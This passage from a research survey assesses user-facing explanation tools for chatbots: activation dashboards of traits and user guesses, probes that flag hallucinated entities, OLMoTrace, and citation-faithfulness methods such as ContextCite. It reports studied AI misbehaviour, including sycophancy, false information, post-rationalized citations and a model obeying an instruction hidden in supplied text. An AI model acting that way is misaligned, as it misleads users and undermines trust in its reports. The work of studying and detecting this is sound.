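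Karny and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too easy, or the session too short, for the chart to matter. One participant asked the chatbot for honesty and noticed that honesty had little weight in the chart. The chatbot then gave false information. The chart could have been a useful warning here, but the study found no general increase in participants' confidence that they could predict unintended behavior.

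### Following the scores through a conversation

A follow-up by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, tested a chart that changes during the chat. A chatbot's behavior can drift over a long conversation, and a chart based only on its instructions would not show this.

The new system scored Llama-3.1-8B on six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy, romanticness, sophistication and roboticness. To check the scores, the researchers had Claude write 100 sets of instructions for each trait, ten at each level from 1 to 10. The requested level explained at least 90% of the variation in the scores for each trait (R² ≥ 0.90). Three people, including one of the researchers, also rated 60 of the sets, and their ratings differed from the requested level by about one point on average.

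The study had 246 participants, each of whom chatted for ten minutes with two chatbots, a helpful assistant and a bolder one willing to play any character. Nobody saw a chart in the first session. For the second, the researchers divided them into three groups:

- 81 people saw only definitions of the traits.
- 85 saw a chart of the scores for the chatbot's instructions, which stayed the same throughout.
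- 80 saw a chart that changed after every message, with a history of each trait and a pulsing signal for the one that had changed most.

Participants rated the six traits before and after each chat. The researchers converted the ratings to the same scale as the scores, from −1 to 1, and calculated each person's error:

error = √(average over the six traits of (rating − score)²)

The main analysis measured error as the gap between people's final ratings and the chatbot's average scores over the whole conversation. People who saw either chart had smaller errors than people who saw none, with an effect size of −0.36. Effect size here is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. If the errors follow a bell curve, an effect of this size means that a random person with a chart has a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of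 the time. The changing chart also did better than the fixed one, with an effect size of −0.32. The benefit was concentrated in conversations with the role-playing chatbot, whose traits varied more.

The charts may also have limited overconfidence. People who didn't see a chart came to rate their own ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher on a seven-point scale, without good reason. Ratings didn't increase among people who saw one. This finding is weaker than the main result because the increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), and a significant change in one group but not the other doesn't show that the groups differ.

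### Reading the chatbot or reading the dial

The study counted a rating as accurate if it matched the chatbot's internal scores, and two of the three groups had seen internal scores. Someone who copied the chart would have given accurate ratings by this measure without understanding the chatbot any better. The effect was largest (−0.49) for the ratings people made before the chat, when the chart was next to the form. Karny and colleagues treat those ratings mainly as a check that people could read the chart.

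For the main result, the researchers respond that participants had to judge the whole conversation, which means combining many readings rather than reporting one. This is a fair answer to the objection that participants copied a single value. But a person who averages the dial's readings is still only reporting what it showed, and the changing chart kept a history of every earlier score. The study shows that people can follow the display and remember it. Whether they also understood the chatbot better depends on whether the scores are right about its behavior.

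The scores may not always be accurate. In the first session, without charts, people's ratings were further from the scores after the chat than before it. With the assistant, the average gap rose from 0.57 to 0.64. Karny and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's replies don't help people understand its underlying behavior. But people may have judged the replies correctly, and the scores may not have matched the replies.

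One participant asked for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. The participant ignored the chart, judged the replies by reading them, and gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The researchers describe the replies as supportive on the surface, but the empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38, so the participant's rating counted as a very large error. An ordinary user would probably call the rating correct.

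The way the researchers built the scores might explain such a mismatch. To get unempathetic responses, they told the chatbot to focus only on facts, so a practical answer about a career or a pension could score as unempathetic without being cold. The zero point is also arbitrary. In the two-activation example, the average unempathetic response, (1, 1), scores 0.5, and the average empathetic one scores 1.5. The halfway point is 1, but the chart would label every score above 0 "empathetic". With different averages, an arbitrary zero point could make warm replies look unempathetic. The R² test can't detect this, because its result stays the same if every score shifts by the same amount.

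The study does not establish that the scores predict behavior in natural conversations. Claude wrote both the instructions for the R² test and the messages for a second test, which checked whether a message designed to bring out a trait changed its score. With the assistant, such messages raised the empathy score by 0.66 but the sycophancy score by only 0.06. A user watching for flattery might therefore see the score barely change when the chatbot starts to flatter them. To test the scores directly, researchers could have independent readers rate the chatbot's replies in the participants' own conversations, then compare those ratings with the scores the system had already logged.

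Karny and colleagues might answer that the scores are valuable because they can differ from the text. In their example, a model gives in to a user's bias and becomes less accurate, but its reply shows no sign of this. That could happen, but a score that contradicts the text needs other evidence to support it. The researchers could add a trait's direction to the activations and check whether the replies change, as Chen and colleagues did with TalkTuner, or check whether the empathy score falls before the replies become colder.

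### What a product would need

Only someone who controls the model can read its activations. The companies behind the leading assistants could build a dashboard, as could anyone running an open model on their own computer, but an outside developer who receives only text could not. Calculating six trait scores in Llama-3.1-8B takes about 25,000 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the billions of operations needed to generate each word.

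Testing a display would cost more than running it. The prototypes use models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and their probes and directions don't carry over to other models, so a company would have to build and check them again for each new release. Even on Llama-3.1-8B, the first directions for toxicity and sycophancy did poorly in validation, and the researchers had to generate more responses and use a stronger model to rate them.

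Inferred demographics also raise privacy problems. A system that shows users their estimated income can store the estimate too, and some TalkTuner users worried that advertisers would get such information. Five were uncomfortable seeing the guesses at all, and one participant said a poor user might dislike having to select "low" status. But hiding the panel does not stop the model from using what it has inferred. Another participant said, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it". A company could calculate the guesses only when a user opens the panel and delete them afterwards. Chen and colleagues add that users who pin a value do not have to type that personal detail into the chat, so it stays out of the history.

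Some controls would be unsafe to offer. Holmov and colleagues found that changing a model's guess about the user's intentions could change whether it refused the same harmful request. A company might let users correct the model's guess about their age, but it could hardly let them change the guess about their intentions. The company also controls what the display shows, and Karny and colleagues warn that a company could make its chatbot look less sycophantic than it is. Users could not detect this, so an outside auditor would need access to the model's activations to check the display.

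Users have little attention to spare for a dashboard. People rated the changing chart as less clear than the fixed one, and its signal pulsed after every message, even when no trait had changed much. A product should probably alert users only when a reading crosses a threshold that predicts trouble, but nobody has established such thresholds for these traits. A single reading tied to a decision the user has to make, such as a probe's warning that a claim may be false, would take less attention than a chart with twelve labels.

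### Verdict by the five tests

| Test | Guesses about the user | Scores for the chatbot's traits |
|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | Partly. Altering the activations alters the answers, but probes trained on artificial conversations can fail on real ones. | Not shown. The scores follow artificial instructions closely, but may not match replies in ordinary conversations. |
| Can a layperson understand it? | Yes. A label such as "older adult" needs no training. | Partly. People found the charts usable, but "unempathetic" may only mean factual. |
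| Does it improve the user's judgement? | It helped people find biased answers. Nobody has tested whether they accept better advice. | Not shown. People's ratings moved closer to the scores, which is a different thing. |
| Can the user act on it? | Yes. She can correct a guess and compare the answers, though other guesses may change too. | To some extent. She can reword her messages or instructions, but people who saw the first chart did not revise more. |
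| Can it run in a product? | Yes, if the company controls the model, but the error rate on current assistants is unknown. | Yes, on the same condition and with the same gap. |

Neither kind of dashboard is ready for deployment. The one that shows the chatbot's guesses about the user is the better candidate for a larger trial, because users know their own age and education and can immediately see when a guess is wrong, but they have no comparable way to check a sycophancy score.

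## Warning marks on claims a chatbot may have invented

Suppose the assistant tells the tenant that her landlord can't charge for repainting, and cites a 2016 court ruling that doesn't exist. A chart of the chatbot's empathy won't warn her, but a probe might, if it could detect from the model's activations that the ruling was invented. The chat window could then highlight the doubtful words while the model was still writing. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect such inventions while a model writes long answers.

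Obeso and colleagues use probes to look for invented names, dates, citations and similar items, which they call entities. An entity has a clear beginning and end, so software can score it as soon as it appears. But many errors are false statements about real things. For example, "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" names a real academy, but the person may never have been elected. The probes catch some errors of this kind, although Obeso and colleagues did not design them to.

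### Labels from web search

To train a probe, the researchers needed long answers with every false entity labelled. They asked several open models thousands of questions about subjects such as medicine, famous people and court cases, and told the models to give as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one, and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinations.

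These labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In another check, the researchers planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia. Claude caught 80.6% of them but also rejected 15.8% of the unaltered entities. A probe trained on such labels may learn to mark true facts that are hard to find online, and its measured accuracy partly reflects agreement with Claude.

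### Training the probe

The detector is a linear probe that reads the activations 95% of the way through the network's layers. It gives every token a probability of belonging to a false entity, and the entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens.

The labels cover whole entities, but the error may be in one token. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore train the probe on two kinds of error:

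loss = (1 − ω) × error on every token + ω × error on each entity's highest-scoring token

The value of ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the probe learns from every token. By the end, only one token in a false entity has to score high, while every token in a true entity has to score low.

A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights inserted into the model's layers. These can change what the model writes, so training penalizes departures from its original behavior. With a suitable penalty, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept its score on a general knowledge test and lost little detection accuracy.

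### Accuracy and cost

The main rival is semantic entropy. To calculate it, software has the model write the same passage several times, here ten, and groups the versions that mean the same thing. The more evenly the versions spread over different meanings, the higher the entropy and the likelier it is that the model is guessing:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here *p*(*c*) is the share of versions with meaning *c*. Another baseline, perplexity, measures how improbable the model considered each token it chose.

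The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model tested. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false entity scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing gives 0.5. The other columns show how many false entities each method catches when it flags 10% of the true ones.

| Method | AUC, general questions | False entities caught | AUC, medical questions | False entities caught |
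|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

The probes had not been trained on the medical questions, so their accuracy there is encouraging. Asking the model whether a sentence in its long answer contained a hallucination worked much less well, with an AUC between 0.58 and 0.68 for the two Llama models.

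The linear probe, like the trait scores on a dashboard, adds almost no computation to an answer, whereas semantic entropy requires ten extra passages for every entity. Labelling the probe's training data takes the most work, but labels from one model's answers can train a probe for another, and Obeso and colleagues have published their labels.

### What one mark is worth

A detector with an AUC of 0.90 can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. The following numbers are invented, although the two rates are close to those of the LoRA probe. A chatbot's answers contain 1,000 named items, of which 50 are false. The probe catches 70% of the false ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

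- false items flagged: 0.7 × 50 = 35
- true items flagged: 0.1 × 950 = 95

That makes 130 flags, of which 35 (27%) are right. A marked court ruling is therefore still more likely to be real than invented, so the tenant should look it up rather than dismiss it. Of the 870 unmarked items, 15 (1.7%) are false, compared with 5% of all items before the probe ran.

Marks like these would help a reader who checks the flagged items. If she looks up all 130, she finds 35 errors, while 130 items picked at random would contain six or seven. A reader who deletes every flagged item instead would not benefit, because she would lose nearly three true items for each false one. The 15 unflagged errors might also become harder to catch if readers assume that unmarked text has been verified.

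The value of a mark depends heavily on how often the chatbot is wrong:

| False items per 1,000 | Flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 280 | 75% |
| 50 | 130 | 27% |
| 10 | 106 | 7% |

The same probe would therefore produce mostly false alarms on a very accurate assistant, and users would probably learn to ignore the warnings. A company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the probe would then miss more errors.

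The share of flags that are right can vary just as widely for a real probe. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a linear probe whose flags were right 88% of the time on one set of answers and 12% on another, although its AUC fell only from 0.90 to 0.83.

Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production. They also tried having the model stop and say "I don't know" whenever a probe scored a token above 0.5. On 100 difficult factual questions, this would cut Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers from about 55 to 9, but also its right answers from about 21 to 10.

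### Tests on other data

Some reported successes of hallucination detectors are due to flawed test data. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. In four of these, the prompt contained both a right and a wrong answer. On one of the four, a control that only compared the wording of the two answers, without looking inside any model, had an AUC of 0.98. The researchers' own probe scored 0.96 on that dataset, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

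Two of the other datasets contained freely written answers. On HaluBench, two probes reached 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B, but the wording control scored 0.77, so part of their success may also come from wording. On RAGTruth, the same probes did no better than guessing (0.47 and 0.46). Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that no method exceeded 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table lists one at 0.78, which compares activations across ten answers to the same question.

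*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found the same weakness when scoring individual tokens. On RAGTruth answers from a Mistral model, linear probes had an AUC of 0.54 to 0.57, while a method that did not use activations reached 0.77 to 0.83.

Neither paper refutes the results of Obeso and colleagues, whose probe was not among the 22. RAGTruth tests whether an answer stays true to documents given to the model, whereas Obeso and colleagues looked for false claims about the world. An assistant that summarises the tenant's lease could misstate a clause without inventing any name or date. The probe might miss that error, so a company would have to test it separately for each kind of task.

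Other work has improved the probes. A linear probe usually reads one set of activations, while an attention probe learns which positions in the text to read. In *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing* (2026), attention probes raised the AUC by up to 0.23 when predicting a hallucination before the model starts its answer. The interpretability company Goodfire uses one probe to find where an entity begins and ends and a second to detect whether it may be invented. If the second probe flags it, the model adds a correction or retraction to its answer.

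NVIDIA's *UniProbe* does something similar for models that describe images. It detects doubtful tokens and has the model choose again, which reduced the number of objects the model invented by up to 55% and made answers 6% slower. Users see a better answer with no warning, so they avoid false alarms but can't tell which words the software has replaced.

### What the mark explains

A mark on "2016" means the model's activations at that word resemble those the probe was trained to associate with false entities. It does not explain why the model wrote 2016 rather than 2014, or why it answered that the landlord can't charge for repainting. The tenant can use the mark to choose a word to check, but not to find a flaw in the argument.

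The mark may not even reflect the model's own doubt. Obeso and colleagues used probes on one model to test answers written by another. The AUC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe tested its own model's answers. The probe must therefore be detecting something that another model can also detect from the text, such as an oddly specific claim about an obscure person. Explanations in words had the same limitation, because another model's explanation was nearly as useful for predicting an answer as the model's own.

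*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) suggests that probes may miss some errors because activations mainly show whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, rather than whether the result is true. Suppose a scientist was born in Lyon but worked in Paris all her life, and the model gives Paris as her birthplace. It has recalled a strong association, much as it would recall a correct birthplace, so a probe may not detect the error. The paper found such errors more often on popular topics, where users might expect the assistant to be reliable.

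There is some evidence that related signals affect what a model does. Obeso and colleagues cite research that found directions in a model's activations that track whether it knows an entity and influence whether it answers or declines. But Obeso and colleagues did not alter their own probe's direction to see whether the model stopped inventing things.

### What people do with signs of uncertainty

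People are poor at judging from an answer's text whether it is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were correct. Those who saw the models' ordinary explanations distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities and not shown to participants, achieved 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes.

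In a second experiment, the explanations began with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", and people were more confident in the answers when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. Here people were better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, but their own answers were no more accurate. They had little knowledge of their own to use. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

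The wording of a warning also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did.

Their own experiment is closer to a chat window with marks. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw each word shaded red according to how low a probability the model gave it. A third group saw a single percentage for the whole answer, and a fourth saw a diagram with a percentage for each argument.

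| | No marks | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Participants' accuracy | 65.7% | 64.8% |

The shading made people agree with the AI more, by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong. Perhaps they took the unshaded words as confirmed. Some participants said the shading showed them where to check, but others disliked it. The diagram's drawback was that people who saw it searched the web for only 24.7% of the questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without marks. None of the three displays improved accuracy significantly.

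These marks were based on token probabilities, which Obeso and colleagues found much less informative than a probe in long answers. A better signal might help more, as an experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues on AI-written code suggests. Highlighting the code that a programmer would probably need to edit was helpful, while highlighting code the model had rated improbable was not.

Online experiments may also underestimate how much people check. In Kim and colleagues' study of chatbot explanations, participants clicked on sources 25.8% of the time online and 63.8% in a smaller study under more natural conditions. Researchers could easily design a better trial by giving three groups long answers with known errors, one with the probe's marks, one with the same number of random marks, and one with none. They could then count how many errors each group finds and how many true statements it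 rejects.

### From a probe to a product

OpenInterp, a developer of interpretability software, has put a detector of this kind, *FabricationGuard*, online. Anyone can type a question to the open model Qwen3.6-27B and see a score between 0 and 1 computed from the model's activations. The score is green below 0.4 and red above 0.684, and users can choose to have high-scoring answers replaced with a statement of uncertainty. The score applies to the prompt as a whole, so it can't show the tenant which item in a long answer to check.

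This is a demonstration, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether any commercial assistant shows users a similar signal, because a confidence label in a chat window would look the same whether it came from activations, token probabilities or a second model.

A developer without access to an assistant's activations could add marks by having an open model read the finished answer and running the probe on that model's activations. The probe in *Grounding Probes* (2026) works this way and takes less than half a millisecond once the open model has processed the text.

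### Verdict by the five tests

| Test | Warning marks from a probe |
|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | Partly. The mark reflects a real internal signal that goes with error, but it gives no reason for the answer, and nobody has shown that this signal causes the invention. |
| Can a layperson understand it? | The highlight is easy to see. Its meaning is easy to get wrong, because most marked items may be true and some unmarked ones false. |
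| Does it improve the user's judgement? | Not shown. Marks based on token probabilities made people accept more right and wrong answers alike, and the studies here did not test marks from a probe. |
| Can the user act on it? | Yes. She knows which name, date or citation to look up first. |
| Can it run in a product? | Yes, at almost no extra cost for a linear probe. Its error rate is known for some open models on some kinds of question, but varies widely between tasks. |

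These marks are not ready for deployment, but they have a clearer use than a chart of personality traits, because the user can find out whether a marked claim is true by looking up one item. A product should present a mark as "check this" rather than "false", and tell users that unmarked text has not been verified. It should also make checking quick, since a highlighted court ruling is of little use to a tenant who doesn't know where to look it up.

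## Links from an answer to its sources

A link can take the tenant to the court ruling that the assistant cited, or show her that the ruling doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted rulings invented by an AI system. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) uses the case as a warning. Search-based assistants link to the web pages they retrieved for a question. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, has built OLMoTrace, which links an answer to matching text in the model's training data.

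### How OLMoTrace finds a match

Anyone can put a question to one of Ai2's Olmo models on its public website, the Playground, and click a button below the answer. A few seconds later the site highlights parts of the answer and lists training documents that contain the same words. Users can read more of each document, and for most of those from the main training stage they can find the address of the original web page. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe five steps:

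1. The software finds every passage of the answer that appears word for word in the training data. It ignores passages that run past the end of a sentence and those that lie inside a longer match.
2. It keeps the rarest passages, one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage. If more than ten contain it, the software picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping passages and repeated documents.
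5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search-engine score for shared words, using the question and answer together as the search query. Stronger colors mark the more relevant matches.

To measure rarity, the software multiplies the share of the training data that each token makes up:

probability of a passage = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × …

If five common words each make up 2% of the data, multiplying their frequencies gives 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion. For two rare words that each make up one millionth of the data, the result is one in a trillion, so the two-word phrase ranks higher. An early version kept the longest passages instead, and the documents it found were less relevant.

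The training data of Olmo 2 32B contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, too much to read through for every answer, so Ai2 sorted every position in the data in advance by the text that follows it. Looking up a phrase then works like finding a word in a dictionary and takes about 40 steps. If the phrase is missing, its neighbors in the sorted list show how much of it does occur. In a test on 98 answers averaging 458 tokens, finding the matches and documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

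Many of the documents are of little use to a reader. GPT-4o rated 63.3% of the first-listed documents, and 55.1% of those in the top five, as being on the right topic. Its ratings mostly agreed with a human expert's.

Ai2 launched the feature in April 2025 for three models: Olmo 2 32B, Olmo 2 13B and the smaller OLMoE. In November 2025 it added its next generation of models, which Ai2's *Olmo 3* describes as having "full traceability back to training data". Any company could offer the same feature for its own model if it indexed all the training data, but many companies keep that data private.

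### Why a match doesn't show a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. Ai2 is less careful in a passage about Olmo 3, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, where it promises that users can see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

Suppose an Olmo model tells the tenant that "normal wear and tear is the landlord's responsibility", and OLMoTrace finds ten documents with these words. The model may have learned the rule from hundreds of other pages that phrase it differently, in which case it would have given the same answer without those ten. It may also have assembled this ordinary phrase from its parts without relying on any page that contains it.

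The opposite error is just as likely, because a page that did teach the model the rule won't appear if its wording differs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) demonstrates this by renaming the variables in code snippets and searching for the originals. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse than a rival method on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

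To show that a document caused an answer, someone would have to train the model without that document and see whether the answer changes. *TRAK* (2023) uses a smaller version of this test, in which researchers train an existing model further on a collection of abstracts and note which facts the model gets right only afterwards. They can then check whether a tracing method finds the abstracts responsible. Other methods estimate each document's influence from gradients, but Liu and colleagues consider the computation impossible for trillions of tokens.

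Word-for-word matching also reveals little about a model's conclusions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace to moral judgements by Olmo 2 32B. The model's reasoning contained 86% of the matched tokens, its explanation 12% and its decision about 1%. The decision's share is small partly because a decision takes only a few words. But a tenant who asks whether the landlord can keep the deposit most wants that decision explained.

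A match can still be a useful lead. Ai2's *Going beyond open data* reports that Olmo 2 13B gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its main training data stopped in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in examples from a later training stage, and Ai2 removed such dates from the data for the 32B model. A developer can act on a lead like this by changing the data, but the tenant can only read the documents as she would search results and decide whether she trusts the people who wrote them.

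### Correct citations and faithful ones

Assistants such as Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question, so the model can use and cite them in its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also influenced what the model wrote.

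Their example is a model that says Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that says the same. The citation is correct, but the model could easily have known the answer from training and then picked a page that agreed with it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. There are four possibilities:

| | The model used the page | The model did not use the page |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | Correct and faithful | Correct, but attached to an answer from memory |
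| The page doesn't support the claim | The model misread the page | The citation is wrong, and the page had no influence |

The tenant can open the cited page to check whether it supports the answer, but this won't tell her whether the citation is faithful, meaning that the system relied on the page when it wrote the answer. Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards, so their citations can be correct but are never faithful.

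Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer with citations. They asked it real questions from the Natural Questions dataset and supplied five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a different passage, and asked again. The phrase alone gives no information about penguins, so a model that cites the altered passage for it may only be matching words.

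The model repeated its earlier statement in 63% to 70% of cases. In those cases, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time when the researchers had chosen the passage at random, 57% when the model had considered the passage relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract describes this result as showing that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which goes too far. The 57% is how often the model cited an already relevant passage after a phrase was planted in it, and ordinary citations may be better. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one model and that adding text might have changed how it reached its answer. Still, the experiment shows that a model trained to cite its sources can cite a passage because it contains the right words.

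If a citation for a simple fact is correct but unfaithful, the tenant loses little, because the page still supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues worry more about law and medicine, where documents are hard to check. Suppose the assistant states an old rule about deposits that it learned in training, and cites a long statute that has since replaced that rule. The statute mentions deposits throughout, so the tenant might not notice that it doesn't contain the rule.

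### Removing sentences from the supplied text

A company can find out whether a passage influenced an answer by removing the passage. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes sentences from the text supplied to a model and measures how the probability of the original answer changes. It produces its explanation using the erasure test that Jacovi and Goldberg describe.

Suppose the assistant retrieves a page with three sentences:

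1. Landlords may deduct the cost of repairing damage.
2. Landlords must pay for repainting after normal wear.
3. The housing office is open on weekdays.

A tenant asks whether her landlord can charge her for repainting, and the assistant answers "No". The software removes one sentence at a time and calculates the probability *p* that the model would still give this answer. It converts *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1.

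| Sentences kept | Probability of "No" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.95 | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.88 | 2 |

A sentence's score is the drop in the log-odds of "No" when that sentence is removed. Sentence 2 scores 2 − (−2) = 4, so it is the main reason for the answer. Sentence 1 scores 2 − 3 = −1, so it made "No" less likely, and sentence 3 scores 0. Adding the scores predicts the effect of removing several sentences. With all three removed, the log-odds should be 2 − (4 − 1 + 0) = −1, a probability of 0.27. If the model's real probability is close to that, the scores describe its behavior well, and the page has changed the model's answer.

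Removing one sentence at a time fails when a page makes the same point twice. If a fourth sentence said the same as sentence 2, the model could rely on either, so both would score 0. ContextCite instead removes random groups of sentences and fits the scores to all the results at once, which would give each of the two about half the credit. The fitting method favors scores of zero because an answer usually depends on only a few sentences. This keeps the number of runs low. Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 for a text of 98 sentences.

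The researchers tested ContextCite on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. Removing the sentences it ranked highest generally reduced the probability of the answer at least as much as removing those picked by other methods, such as reading the model's attention weights. ContextCite can also expose manipulation. When the researchers hid an instruction in the supplied text and the model obeyed it, ContextCite ranked that instruction first more than 95% of the time.

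A high score doesn't mean that the sentence supports the answer. If the model had misread sentence 1 and told the tenant that repainting counts as repairing damage, sentence 1 would score highest. Seeing it next to the answer could help her notice the mistake, whereas an ordinary citation might point to nothing useful. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was better at judging its own answers when it saw only the top-ranked sentences, but they did not test whether people also judge answers better this way.

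### What users do with links

In the chatbot experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, source links made people rely less on wrong answers. But links can also make an answer look reliable to people who never open them. Biswas and Lin cite an experiment in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak.

More detailed links don't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that splits a chatbot's answer and its source papers into single claims and matches them. The interface marks claims that the papers may not support and lists relevant claims that the answer left out. This list could be especially useful because Park and colleagues found that readers are worst at noticing omissions.

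In the study, 26 NASA researchers each edited two drafts that a language model had written about papers on Mars exploration. They could question a chatbot about the papers, with PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links from each sentence to its source text for the other.

| | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance on the draft (1 = unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
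| Confidence in their own work (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants trusted the model significantly less with PaperTrail (effect size 0.44), and usability was also significantly lower. Their reliance on the model, calculated from the number of words each person changed, did not differ significantly. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that learning the interface may have left participants too little time to edit, since each task was meant to take about 20 minutes. A new question took about 90 seconds to answer, although participants could avoid the wait by choosing prepared questions.

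The measure of reliance is also weak. It counts a corrected error the same as a change of style, so people with PaperTrail may have made better edits without making more of them. The interface also marked claims in the chatbot's answers, while the researchers measured changes to a separate draft that had no marks. Someone who distrusted the answers would still have had to work out which sentences of the draft were wrong.

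Links to individual claims don't help much if the assistant searched the wrong files. *VizCopilot* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 people a map of a company's documents that highlighted the ones a chatbot had retrieved. The map helped them notice and correct a poor selection, but was of limited help in verifying the answers.

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Biswas and Lin, who analyzed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The conversations, mostly with ChatGPT and similar assistants, came from people who had shared them publicly or agreed to their collection. In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was responding to something that could be checked. In these pairs, 31.9% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a written web address.

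Both figures are uncertain. In a small check, about a third of the references to authority were false matches, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. The second is probably too low, because the records don't preserve every link. For example, only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers in the data contain a web address, even though Perplexity is built around search.

Users asked for evidence or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies, and continued without visible doubt in the rest. The rate varied widely between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such exchanges, users questioned more than 70% of the answers. Some users who showed no doubt may have checked elsewhere, but the records don't include clicks or web searches, so the study doesn't measure how often people open links. It also counts a question like "Are you sure?" as checking, even though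 the user is only asking the system that made the claim.

### Which question a link answers

Links to sources are probably the most widely deployed explanations of language model answers. A search-based assistant has already retrieved the pages, so linking to them takes almost no extra work, and the company doesn't need to read the model's activations or train a probe for each new model. Users also already know how to use links. Companies benefit from retrieval even if nobody clicks the links, because it gives the model information more recent than its training data.

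A link helps the tenant check whether a source supports the claim. This is often what she needs, and Fok and Weld recommend this kind of check. But a link doesn't show why the model made the claim. Even if all the citations are correct, they don't show whether her spelling affected the answer or whether the assistant passed over a ruling in her favor.

### Verdict by the five tests

| Test | OLMoTrace | Citations in search assistants | ContextCite |
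|---|---|---|---|
| Is it faithful? | No. The match is real, but it doesn't show that the document influenced the answer. | Uncertain. A correct citation may have played no part in the answer. | Largely, for the supplied text. It can't trace what the model learned in training. |
| Can a layperson understand it? | The matches are easy to read but easy to mistake for the model's sources. | Yes, if the cited passage is short and clear. | Probably, though nobody has tested this with users. |
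| Does it improve the user's judgement? | Not shown. | Yes, in one experiment, where links reduced reliance on wrong answers. | Not shown for people. |
| Can the user act on it? | She can read the documents and judge who wrote them. | She can compare the page with the claim. | She can correct or remove a misleading sentence and ask again. |
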